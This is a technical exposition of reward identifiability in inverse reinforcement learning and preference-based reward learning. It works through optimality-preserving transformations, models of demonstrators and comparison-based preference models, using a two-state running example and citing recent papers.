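In the running example, a learner that knows the advantages −0.8, 0, 0 and −0.38 still doesn't know the optimal values v0 and v1 of the two ordinary states. The average rewards are v0 − 0.8 for "stop", v0 − 0.9 · v1 for "go", v1 for "finish" and v1 − 0.38 − 0.9 · v0 for "back". If the learner finds out that "stop" gives 1 and "finish" gives 2, then v0 must be 1.8 and v1 must be 2, which determines the other two rewards.

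Knowing one average reward in each non-terminal state is always enough to recover the reward function. The value of each such state then equals a known number plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and these equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Economists resolve the same ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state.

### From advantages to optimal policies

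A learner that knows only which policies are optimal from every state has less to go on, namely where A* is zero. The rewards that fit this evidence are related by what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. R2 is such a transformation of R1 if there is a function Ψ of states with

Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · [R2(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R1.

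Ψ is the optimal value function of R2. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R1, so the maximum of the left-hand side over actions is Ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation for R2, and its only solution is V*_R2. The left-hand side is therefore Q*_R2(s, a), and equality holds exactly when a is optimal under R2. By the definition, equality also holds exactly when a is optimal under R1, so R1 and R2 have the same optimal actions. Conversely, if R1 and R2 have the same optimal actions, Ψ = V*_R2 satisfies the definition.

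We can construct every reward that fits by first choosing any value Ψ(s) for each non-terminal state. We then set the average reward of each optimal action to Ψ(s) minus γ times the expected Ψ at the next state, and the average reward of every other action to anything lower than the same formula gives for that action.

If Ψ(s0) = −4 and Ψ(s1) = 10 in the running example, "finish" must give a reward of 10 and "go" must give −4 − 9 = −13. "Stop" can give anything below −4, say −7, and "back" anything below 10 + 3.6 = 13.6, say 13. The agent still goes and then finishes under this reward, even though "go" has the lowest immediate reward and "back" has a higher one than "finish". The total value of "back" is only 13 − 3.6 = 9.4, because it leads to s0, which has a value of −4.

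| Reward | Stop | Go | Finish | Back | True Q*? | True A*? | True optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Shaped, Φ(s1) = 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.5 | −0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| True reward doubled | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Ψ(s0) = −4, Ψ(s1) = 10 | −7 | −13 | 10 | 13 | no | no | yes |
| Rival candidate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | no | no | no |

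Redistribution, shaping and multiplication by a positive number are special cases of optimality-preserving transformations, with Ψ equal to V*, V* − Φ and c · V* respectively. Shaping doesn't change how much expected return each mistake loses, but optimality-preserving transformations in general can make a trivial mistake disastrous, or the reverse.

Some kinds of data are neither more nor less informative than Q*. Skalse and colleagues give the example of exact returns for whole trajectories. These returns distinguish rewards of 11 and −10 for two equally likely outcomes from a reward of 0.5 for both, but Q* does not, because it depends only on the expected reward. However, shaping whose potential is 0 at every possible start state and nonzero elsewhere changes Q* and leaves the returns unchanged.

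A learner with both kinds of data could recover the reward of every step that can occur from the start. Any remaining difference from the true reward would have to be a shaping term that averages zero for every action, so Φ(s) would equal γ times the expected Φ at the next state. The largest absolute value of Φ over the states the agent can reach could then be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, Φ would have to be zero in all of those states.

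### The optimal advantage as a reward

A* has one number per state and action, so it can also serve as a reward. Some methods that learn from comparisons may use it this way by accident, so Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

The theorem covers any reward on state-action pairs whose largest value in each state is 0. No return can be positive under such a reward, and an agent that always takes a zero-reward action gets a return of 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0. The future term in the Bellman optimality equation is then 0, so Q* equals the reward, and an action is optimal exactly when its reward is 0.

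The optimal advantage A* meets this condition, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0. When A* is used as the reward, the optimal value is 0 in every state, Q* equals A*, and the optimal actions are the same as under the original reward. An agent that has A* doesn't need to plan, since it can pick the action with the highest immediate reward.

A* is also what shaping produces when the potential is the optimal state value. With Φ = V*, the average shaped reward is

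R̄(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

In the running example, "back" gets 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 − 2 = −0.38. Ng and colleagues had already recommended this potential because it makes the agent's value function zero everywhere, which is easy to learn.

However, finding V* is most of the work of solving the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore uses the agent's current estimate of V* as the potential and updates it during learning. It proves that this method converges when the value function is stored as a table.

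Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent whose rewards are shaped with a fixed potential Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with its action values higher by Φ(s). An agent can therefore need very different amounts of training to reach the same policy under two learned rewards that differ only by shaping.

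When A* is the reward, the planner's discount factor does not affect its choices. Under the true reward of the running example, a planner with γ below 0.5 stops in s0. Under the rewards −0.8, 0, 0 and −0.38, every planner goes and finishes, because the optimal value of every future state is zero. The original discount factor affects behaviour only through A*. If the advantages had been computed with γ = 0.4, they would have been 0 for "stop" and −0.2 for "go", and every planner would stop.

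The result can fail when the advantages themselves come from an undiscounted problem, the setting Knox and colleagues mostly assume. With γ = 1, the advantages in the running example are −1, 0, 0 and 0. An agent that loops forever then gets a return of 0 under A*, which is the best possible, but it also gets 0 under the true reward, where it could have got 2. In this case the result needs a further condition, such as that every policy eventually ends the task.

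When γ is below 1, A* can also serve as a standard form for rewards. Any state-action reward with a maximum of 0 in every state is its own optimal advantage, so among the state-action rewards that share a given A*, only A* itself has this property. Comparing the optimal advantages of two candidate rewards therefore shows whether they differ only by shaping and successor redistribution.

Rewards for noisy agents have a similar standard form. If a policy π gives every action a positive probability, the reward (1/β) · log π(a | s) has a soft optimal value of 0 in every state, and π is its maximum causal entropy policy. At β = 1, this is the economists' trivial reward from the discussion of discount factors. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses rewards of this form to show that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations by maximum likelihood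 is equivalent to one common type of inverse reinforcement learning.

However, A* is an incomplete description of what somebody wants. Under the true reward, starting in s1 is worth 2 and starting in s0 is worth 1.8, but under A* both are worth 0, so A* can't be used to choose where to start. The advantages also depend on the transition probabilities, so using A* may lead to the wrong actions if those probabilities change.

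## Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration records the actions somebody took. What a learner can infer from it about Q* or the reward depends on the data model. The main models assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally, makes random mistakes but makes worse mistakes less often, is still learning, or falls short of the optimum by at most a stated amount.

### An optimal demonstrator

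Suppose the demonstrator's policy π is deterministic and optimal from every state. Let R̄_π list the average reward of π's action in each state, and let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under π. R̄_a and P_a are the same objects for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The Bellman equation V = R̄_π + γP_πV gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R̄_π. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it in any state:

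R̄_π + γP_πV ≥ R̄_a + γP_aV for every action a

Ng and Russell's rewards depend only on the state, so the immediate rewards on the two sides cancel. Substituting for V and dividing by γ gives their condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Both conditions are linear in the reward, so adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward.

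In the running example, suppose "stop" gives reward x, "finish" gives y, and the learner knows that "go" and "back" give 0. It sees the demonstrator go and then finish, so V(s1) = y and V(s0) = 0.9y. Going is at least as good as stopping if x ≤ 0.9y. Finishing is at least as good as going back if y ≥ 0.81y, which means y ≥ 0. The true pair (1, 2) satisfies both conditions, but so do (90, 100), (−5, 0) and the all-zero reward. In the plane of all pairs (x, y), the demonstration rules out about 63% of directions from the origin but does not restrict the distance from it.

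One can also write out the members of the feasible set explicitly, as Metelli and colleagues did in 2021:

R̄(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − C(s, a)

V can be any function of states that is zero at terminal states. C is a penalty that is zero for the demonstrator's action and any non-negative number for the others. The first two terms come from shaping the zero reward with potential −V. If the penalties on the other actions are strictly positive, this is the construction already given for optimality-preserving transformations, with V in place of Ψ. Allowing those penalties to be zero also admits rewards under which other actions tie with the demonstrator's, including the reward that is zero everywhere.

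The learner in the running example has no prior knowledge of any reward, so all four rewards (two values and two penalties) are free parameters. The demonstration therefore restricts their range without reducing the number of dimensions of uncertainty.

These conditions assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's choice in every state. A learner who only watches runs from s0 never sees what a demonstrator who stops there would do in s1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the feasible set by the occupancy measure, so the set constrains behaviour only in states the demonstrator visits. For a demonstrator who stops in s0, this gives x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0.9y. Knowing that the same demonstrator would finish from s1 adds the condition y ≥ 0.9x.

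### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and the frequencies show how much worse one action is than another:

log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β · (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))

At β = 1, this demonstrator goes from s0 with probability 0.690 and finishes from s1 with probability 0.594. The log odds, log(0.690/0.310) = 0.80 and log(0.594/0.406) = 0.38, equal the sizes of the two non-zero optimal advantages. A learner that doesn't know β learns only β times these sizes.

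If β is known, the learner can determine the reward up to shaping and successor redistribution. The demonstrator's mistakes have reduced the four unknown averages to two. If the learner again knows that "go" and "back" give 0, then V(s0) = 0.9 · V(s1) and V(s1) − 0.38 = 0.9 · V(s0). The only solution is V(s1) = 2 and V(s0) = 1.8, which makes x exactly 1 and y 2, whereas the optimal demonstrator left a wedge of possible pairs (x, y) under the same prior knowledge.

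Solving those two equations means dividing by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which magnifies any error in the estimated frequencies. After 1,000 observed choices in s1, the estimated log odds there have a standard error of about 0.064, so the estimate of y has a standard error of about 0.34 even if the learner knows the frequencies in s0 exactly.

A more careful demonstrator can be less informative. At β = 10, the demonstrator stops in s0 about once in 3,000 visits. Someone who observed 1,000 visits would most likely see no stops, and could then conclude only that stopping is probably much worse than not stopping.

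### Demonstrators who maximise entropy

Cao and colleagues study demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy policy. Such a demonstrator's log probabilities are β times the difference between the soft action value and the soft state value V, the log-sum-exp of the soft action values in that state. Rearranging gives every reward that fits:

R̄(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

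They prove that for each choice of V, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has V as its soft value function. Their dimension count agrees with the example. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k values and the policy has n × (k − 1) independent numbers, so n values remain undetermined.

At β = 1, the entropy-maximising demonstrator in the running example chooses "go" in s0 with probability 0.851 and "finish" in s1 with probability 0.352. If "go" and "back" have reward 0, the formula gives soft values of 2.90 for s0 and 3.05 for s1. The reward for "stop" is then log 0.149 + 2.90 = 1, and the reward for "finish" is log 0.352 + 3.05 = 2.

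Economists face the same ambiguity and usually remove it by fixing the reward of one reference action, or anchor, in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the estimated reward still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions for a changed environment can fail.

Researchers often estimate a reward function to predict how people would behave under new conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at rates that have varied little, so past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives.

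In the running example, a wrong anchor produces a reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour but fails when the dynamics change. Suppose an analyst has the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's advantages and wrongly assumes that ending the run gives 0 from either state. The recovered rewards are then 0 for "stop" and "finish", 0.8 for "go" and −1.1 for "back", and they reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly. Now suppose "go" reaches s1 only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in s0. Under the true reward, the best plan is still to go until the agent reaches s1 and then finish, for a value of about 1.64. Under the recovered reward, going back from s1 is now worth 0.79 and finishing is worth 0, so an agent that optimises the recovered reward never finishes and gets 0 under the true one.

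However, Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the demonstrations.

### A second environment or discount factor

Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor, or different transition probabilities, can replace the anchor. Each demonstrator gives an expression for the same reward, with its own unknown value function, and the two expressions must agree. If two pairs of value functions both fit, the differences w and w̃ between them satisfy

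w(s) − γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σ over s′ of τ̃(s′ | s, a) · w̃(s′)

for every state and action, where γ̃ and τ̃ belong to the second demonstrator. Cao and colleagues call the two processes value-distinguishing if, in every solution, w or w̃ is constant across states. One side of the equation is then constant, and that side is the difference between the two candidate rewards. The data therefore determine the reward up to an added constant, or else no reward fits both demonstrators.

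The theorem concerns entropy-maximising demonstrators, but the same algebra works for Boltzmann-rational ones, with A* in place of (1/β) · log π. Suppose a second Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the running example has a discount factor of 0.6. Its optimal advantages are −0.2 for "stop" and −1.28 for "back". With v0 and v1 as the first demonstrator's optimal values and u0 and u1 as the second's, the two expressions for each reward give:

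- Stop: v0 − 0.8 = u0 − 0.2
- Go: v0 − 0.9 · v1 = u0 − 0.6 · u1
- Finish: v1 = u1
- Back: v1 − 0.38 − 0.9 · v0 = u1 − 1.28 − 0.6 · u0

The first three equations give 0.3 · v1 = 0.6, so v1 = 2, and the last gives v0 = 1.8. The learner recovers all four true rewards without knowing any of them beforehand. No constant is left undetermined because terminal states give no reward by convention.

The 0.3 is the difference between the discount factors. If the second demonstrator discounted at 0.89, the learner would divide by 0.01, which would magnify the same error in the estimated advantages about 30 times as much. Cao and colleagues make the general point that, with estimated policies, the conditioning of the linear system is what matters in practice.

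The abstract of "Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" mentions two distinct discount factors without a further condition, but the theorem requires the pair to be value-distinguishing in that case too. If no action affects where the agent goes next, two discount factors don't help, because for any w there is a w̃ that solves the equation in the value-distinguishing condition.

Changing the environment can fail as well. Suppose both demonstrators discount at 0.9, but "go" works only half the time for the second one. Adding 1 to the rewards for "stop" and "finish" and 0.1 to those for "go" and "back" changes neither demonstrator's choices, because it raises the value of both ordinary states by 1 and "go" leads to one of them whether or not it works. So the two demonstrations don't determine how much the agent values staying in the task compared with ending it. If "stop" and "finish"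 each fail half the time instead, leaving the agent where it was, the two demonstrations determine every reward.

A deadline can also supply the variation, because an agent with two steps left plans differently from one with ten. For a reward that doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one policy, observed over a fixed number of steps, identifies the reward up to a constant. One requirement is that there is a time step at which the agent could be in any state. The running example doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent can be in s0 only after an even number of steps and in s1 only after an odd number. Over an even number of steps, a "finish" or "back" follows every "go", so adding 1 to the rewards for "finish" and "back" and subtracting γ from the reward for "go" cancels out.

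Even if the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, behaviour may not determine it uniquely. For example, in a process that alternates between day states and night states, adding c to the reward in every day state and subtracting c/γ in every night state does not change behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that many observed policies are not consistent with any state-only reward.

### How many demonstrations are enough

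These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact choice probabilities. Real data sets are finite, though they can be large. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse how the error shrinks with the number of demonstrations n. Their demonstrators act for a fixed number of steps without discounting, and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The method chooses the weights that minimise the best achievable entropy-regularised value minus the demonstrators' average return, both computed with those weights. (They write β for the weight on entropy, which is 1/β here.)

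A two-step version of the running example shows how this works. Take β = 1, let only y be unknown, and count a single action in the terminal state. There are three possible runs: stop, go and finish, or go and then back. An entropy-maximising agent chooses them with probabilities proportional to e, e^y and 1, or 24%, 67% and 9% when y = 2. If a fraction p̂ of the demonstrations finish, the method minimises

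log(e + e^y + 1) − p̂ · y

At the minimum, the predicted share of finishes equals p̂. The curvature there is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of finishing. When y = 2, the curvature is 0.22, so with 1,000 demonstrations the estimate of y has a standard error of about 0.067.

The expected squared error times the curvature is therefore about 1/n. With d features and a general β, the corresponding figure is d/(βn) when transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the demonstrators. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound of this order that holds with high probability once n is large enough, and show that no estimator in this setting can improve on it by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The divergence between the demonstrators' trajectory distribution and the learned policy's also shrinks like 1/n. Earlier guarantees for the excess loss shrank only like 1/√n,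 so cutting the bound by a factor of 10 took 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times.

Because the bound weights errors by curvature, it allows larger errors where behaviour hardly depends on the reward. If y were 5, the agent would finish in 98% of runs and the curvature would fall to 0.024. The same 1,000 demonstrations would give a standard error of about 0.20. The theorem also assumes that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. When some do, as with reward shaping, the guarantee covers only the differences between weights that affect behaviour.

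The results hold even if the demonstrations do not cover every state and no reward in the class fits exactly. If no reward fits exactly, the estimate approaches the best-fitting one. When transitions are random, the error of this method can exceed d/(βn). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could reach the better rate, but its objective is generally not convex under random transitions. It remains open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting.

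### A demonstrator who is still learning

So far the demonstrator's policy has stayed the same. In the set-up of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, it changes during a single episode of T steps, as the demonstrator learns from rewards that the observer never sees. After each step, the observer produces a new estimate of the reward, or of Q* if the process has several states. In the one-state case, the demonstrator repeatedly chooses among actions with fixed rewards.

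The acting agent is one of two kinds. A no-regret agent may improve in any way, as long as its total reward over an episode of T steps is at most f(T) below the best policy's, where f(T)/T tends to zero. The second kind chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β · R̂_t), where R̂_t is its current estimate of the reward, or of Q* when there are several states. Its estimation errors, added up over time, grow more slowly than T. This agent still makes random mistakes after it has learned the reward, because β stays fixed.

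They measure the learner's error in three ways and add it up over the episode:

- The best-response distance is the reward lost by acting optimally on each estimate in turn.
- The KL measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann-rational policies for the estimate and for the truth. It is large when the estimate leads to frequent choices of bad actions.
- The norm measure is the largest error in any entry of the estimated reward or Q*.

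With several states, the last two measures give more weight to states the agent has visited often. A guarantee is useful if it grows more slowly than T, because the average error per step then tends to zero.

| Error measure | No-regret agent | Boltzmann agent with improving estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | at most 1 + f(T) with one state; number of states + f(T) with several | open |
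| KL measure | grows in proportion to T for some agents | open; conjectured order β√T, times a factor for the number of states and actions |
| Norm measure | grows in proportion to T for some agents | order √(T log T) if the agent's own errors grow like √T |

The impossibility results rely on an agent that chooses the first of two options at every step. The agent has zero regret if the options are worth 1 and 0, and also if both are worth 0.5. The learner sees identical data in the two cases, so in at least one of them its largest error averages 0.25 or more per step. Fixing the sum of the rewards doesn't help, because the sum is 1 in both cases. The two rewards lead to different Boltzmann-rational policies, so the KL measure also grows in proportion to T.

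For the best-response distance, the learner can copy the agent by assigning a reward of 1 to the agent's previous action and 0 to every other action. Acting on this estimate reproduces the agent's choices one step late. If rewards are between 0 and 1, it therefore loses at most what the agent lost, plus 1 for the first guess.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this to several states by copying the agent's previous action in each state, but don't write out a proof. The extension appears to need a further assumption, because a first guess can be irreversible. Suppose one initial action leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a state that gives 0. An agent that knows the right action has no regret. The learner has to guess before it has any data, and if it guesses wrong, its regret is about T instead of at most the number of states.

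For the Boltzmann agent, the learner counts how often the agent has chosen each action and converts the logarithms of these frequencies into rewards. Early choices bias these frequencies, but their influence fades. Suppose the agent chooses evenly between "stop" and "go" on its first 100 visits to s0 and then goes 69% of the time. After 1,000 visits it has gone 67.1% of the time, which implies an advantage gap of 0.71. After 10,000 visits the implied gap is 0.79, close to the true 0.8.

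The error bound has one part for the randomness of the observed choices and another for the agent's mistaken estimates. Both are divided by the probability of the rarest action, which is about 1 in 3,000 for "stop" at β = 10. The bound applies only after the agent has tried every action.

With several states, the learner needs both the sum of the Q* values in each state and the gap between them to recover the whole Q* table. In the running example, the sums are 2.8 and 3.62, and the gaps are 0.8 and 0.38. Choice frequencies give no information about the sums, so the learner can infer only the optimal advantage from behaviour, as with any Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

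Abdel Sadek and colleagues give conjectures for the entries marked "open". In the one-state case, a weaker version already follows from the norm guarantee. If no reward is off by more than ε, the best response loses at most 2ε per step, and the KL divergence is at most 2βε. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T, apart from the steps before the agent has tried every action. The conjectured KL bound, of order β√(kT) for k actions, would be stronger because it doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is.

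They also state that a KL total of f(T) implies a best-response distance of the same order. The printed proof supports only order √(T · f(T)), because it bounds differences between probabilities by the square root of the divergence. If the KL conjecture holds, the proof would give a bound of order T^(3/4) instead of √T, which still grows more slowly than T.

### Demonstrators who fall short by a stated amount

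Kim and colleagues drop the random model of mistakes. They assume that each demonstrator comes with a number ε_k, an upper bound on how far its policy falls short of the best under the true reward. Each demonstrator then rules out every reward under which its shortfall would exceed that bound, and the learner keeps the rewards that survive all the tests. With discounted visits scaled to add up to 1, a reward R̄ passes if some function V of states satisfies

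(1 − γ) · Σ over s of μ0(s) · V(s) − Σ over (s, a) of d_k(s, a) · R̄(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

V(s) ≥ R̄(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of τ(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every s and a

The second condition keeps V at or above the optimal value, so the first condition limits how far each demonstrator falls short of that value. The conditions are linear in R̄ and V, so a linear programme can search the set. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to a fixed number, since otherwise shrinking every reward far enough would satisfy any positive bound.

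Suppose a demonstrator in the running example always goes back once before finishing, so its run is worth 0.729y. As before, "go" and "back" give 0, and x and y are non-negative and sum to 3. If the learner assumes that this demonstrator is optimal, no reward fits. If it instead knows that the demonstrator falls short of the optimal unscaled value by at most 0.35, then neither x nor 0.9y can exceed 0.729y by more than 0.35, so x must lie between 0.95 and 1.47. For every such x, going and finishing directly is within 0.09 of the best plan, even though the learner never saw it demonstrated.

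Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how suboptimal the true optimal policy can look under a surviving reward. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small stated bound. The second requires every reward under which the optimal policy looks bad to be excluded by at least one demonstrator's test, but it doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator.

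They tested the second idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the apparent suboptimality of the true optimal policy fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method. A maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It tends to give high rewards to frequent actions, and most demonstrators ignored any given shortcut. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, the maximum entropy method improved to 0.330, but the feasible-set method reached 0.002.

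In another experiment, a small language model learned to score chains of calls to five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model scored a correct chain above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

A small gap doesn't mean that the learner has found the true reward. A reward that is equal for every state and action, including in terminal states, makes every policy optimal, so it passes every test. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that pass, the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy, such as one that acts at random, by the largest average margin.

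The method also depends on the stated bounds. The demonstrator who goes back once actually falls short by 0.342. If the learner sets the bound at 0.3, it keeps only values of x between about 1.25 and 1.44, which excludes the true value of 1 without any sign of an error. A bound of 0.2 rules out every reward. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data.

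## Learning from comparisons of behaviour

People who cannot demonstrate a task can often tell which of two attempts went better. A learner can show them pairs of attempts, record which one they prefer, and look for a reward function that explains their answers. As with demonstrations, this needs a data model, and researchers disagree about what people are judging. Most work since a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues assumes that people compare the rewards collected in each attempt. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the quality of the decisions made in each attempt.

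### Two models of a preference

People compare segments, which are trajectory fragments without reward information. In Knox and colleagues' datasets, the two segments of a pair have the same length. Each pair has a label (μ1, μ2), which is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they have no preference.

A preference model gives the probability P(σ1 ≻ σ2 | R) that a person with reward R prefers segment σ1 to segment σ2. The learner chooses the candidate reward that minimises the cross-entropy loss:

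loss(R) = −Σ over labelled pairs of [μ1 · log P(σ1 ≻ σ2 | R) + μ2 · log P(σ2 ≻ σ1 | R)]

Minimising the cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the person's answers. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, per comparison, while one that gives 90% probability to the answer the person chose has a loss of 0.11.

The partial return of a segment is its return G. With logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the partial-return model is

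P(σ1 ≻ σ2 | R) = logistic(G(σ1) − G(σ2))

This form is called the Bradley–Terry model in statistics. Multiplying the difference by a factor β changes how consistent the answers are. Here, β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

Knox and colleagues' alternative uses the regret of a segment. For each step, this is the amount by which the action falls short of the best one in that state, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the negative of the optimal advantage. The regret of the segment is the sum over its steps, and the model is

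P(σ1 ≻ σ2 | R) = logistic(regret(σ2) − regret(σ1))

If transitions are deterministic, the values of the states in between cancel. For a segment of n steps that starts in s and ends in s′, this leaves

regret(σ) = V*(s) − [G(σ) + γⁿ · V*(s′)]

The regret model therefore accounts for where a segment starts and ends as well as the reward collected along the way. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50–50 split in preferences. The regret model predicts a preference for the steps towards the goal, which have a regret of 0, over the steps away from it, which have a regret of 4.

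In the running example, two segments can start in s0 and lead to different outcomes. In one, the agent stops and then waits in the terminal state. In the other, it goes and then comes back. Their partial returns are 1 and 0, so the partial-return model predicts that 73% of answers favour stopping. But the agent that came back can still earn 1.8, so its regret is 0.34, compared with 0.8 for stopping. The regret model therefore predicts that 61% of answers favour going and coming back.

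The two models agree in the special case where transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. V*(s) then cancels and V*(s′) is 0, so the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return.

### Identifying the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues compare the models in theory by supposing that people follow a given preference model exactly and judge every possible pair of n-step segments infinitely often. The learner then uses the same preference model to fit a reward and a discount factor, both of which are unknown. The model is identifiable if, for every process, every true reward and every n, each pair (R_hat, γ_hat) that minimises the loss has the same set of optimal policies as the true pair. This requires less than recovering the true reward.

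The regret model assumes that people tend to prefer segments with lower regret. Any solution that minimises the loss must reproduce every preference probability, so it ranks the segments in the same order as the true solution does. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are those made up entirely of optimal actions. Every optimal action begins some such segment, because the agent can continue optimally afterwards. The ranking therefore identifies all the optimal actions, which determine the optimal policies.

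The proof uses only the ranking, so it works whether or not people make mistakes. In the running example, a person who never errs ranks the single steps "go" and "finish" joint first, then "back", then "stop". From this ranking, a learner can infer that it should go in s0 and finish in s1.

If answers are noisy in the way the logistic formula describes, regret comparisons reveal the whole optimal advantage function A*, which is more than the definition requires. This is because the log odds between a segment in which only the first action is suboptimal and a fully optimal segment equal that action's optimal advantage. The learner would obtain the same information from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β. If the discount factor is known, the learner can determine the reward up to shaping and successor redistribution.

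### Where partial return falls short

The partial-return model fails the same test, and Knox and colleagues prove it in three settings.

Suppose that people never make mistakes. An agent can choose a safe action, which gives 0, or a gamble, which gives a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. People who compare partial returns give the same answers in both cases, because they rank the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whatever the size of the prize. Under the regret model, the answers differ. With a prize of 11, people prefer both outcomes of the gamble to the safe one, because gambling was the right decision even if it turned out badly.

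Even without randomness, error-free answers can be insufficient. In the running example, single-step comparisons show that "finish" gives more than "stop", so x, the reward for "finish", is above 1. But going is better than stopping only if x is above 1.11. If x is 1.05, people give the same answers as they would if x were above 1.11, but the agent should stop. Two-step segments would settle this case because they allow a direct comparison of "go, finish" with "stop, wait". Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed segment length, one can build a process in which comparisons are still insufficient, by making one route to the end one step longer than the segments.

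In the second setting, a task's runs can differ in length. Adding a constant to every reward can then make looping optimal, as the running example showed. The constant cancels when people compare equally long segments, so their answers carry no information about it, with or without noise. Knox and colleagues report that, without a stopgap fix, learning with partial return performed catastrophically badly in grid worlds where episodes can end. They suggest this may be one reason researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

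In the third setting, each segment is a single step, so the partial return is the immediate reward and does not depend on the discount factor γ. A learner could know all four rewards of the running example exactly and still not know whether to stop or go, since stopping is best for γ below 0.5. Regret, by contrast, depends on γ even for one step, because Q* does.

### How noise adds information

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of partial returns determine the reward of every step except those that cannot happen. This result and the previous one, which it seems to contradict, are both correct because they concern different comparisons. Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of unequal length, including an empty one, and assume that the learner knows γ and β.

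When people compare one step with the empty fragment, they judge whether the step is better than nothing. The log odds that they prefer the step are β times its reward. In the running example, people prefer "finish" to nothing 88% of the time if it gives 2, and 95% of the time if an extra 1 makes it 3, so these comparisons reveal the constant. Comparisons between segments of equal length can also reveal it if some segments continue past the end. Waiting in the terminal state earns 0 by definition, so a segment of only waiting works like an empty fragment.

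Error-free answers show only which segment has the higher return. Under the logistic model, people make more mistakes when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes also measures the gap between them. In the gamble, the log odds of preferring the prize to the safe outcome are either 11β or 9β, and the log odds of preferring the safe outcome to the loss are 10β. The ratio of these log odds shows whether the prize is bigger than the loss, even if β is unknown.

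With finite data, the amount of noise also matters. At β = 1, people choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9, so the learner could tell almost nothing about which value is right from a few thousand answers. At β = 0.1, people choose the safe outcome 25% of the time if the prize is 11 and 29% if it is 9, and roughly 500 answers are enough to separate the two by two standard errors. Skalse and colleagues stress that this information comes from the exact form of the noise. If people instead gave the wrong answer 10% of the time however large the difference, the learner could again infer only the order of the outcomes from the frequencies.

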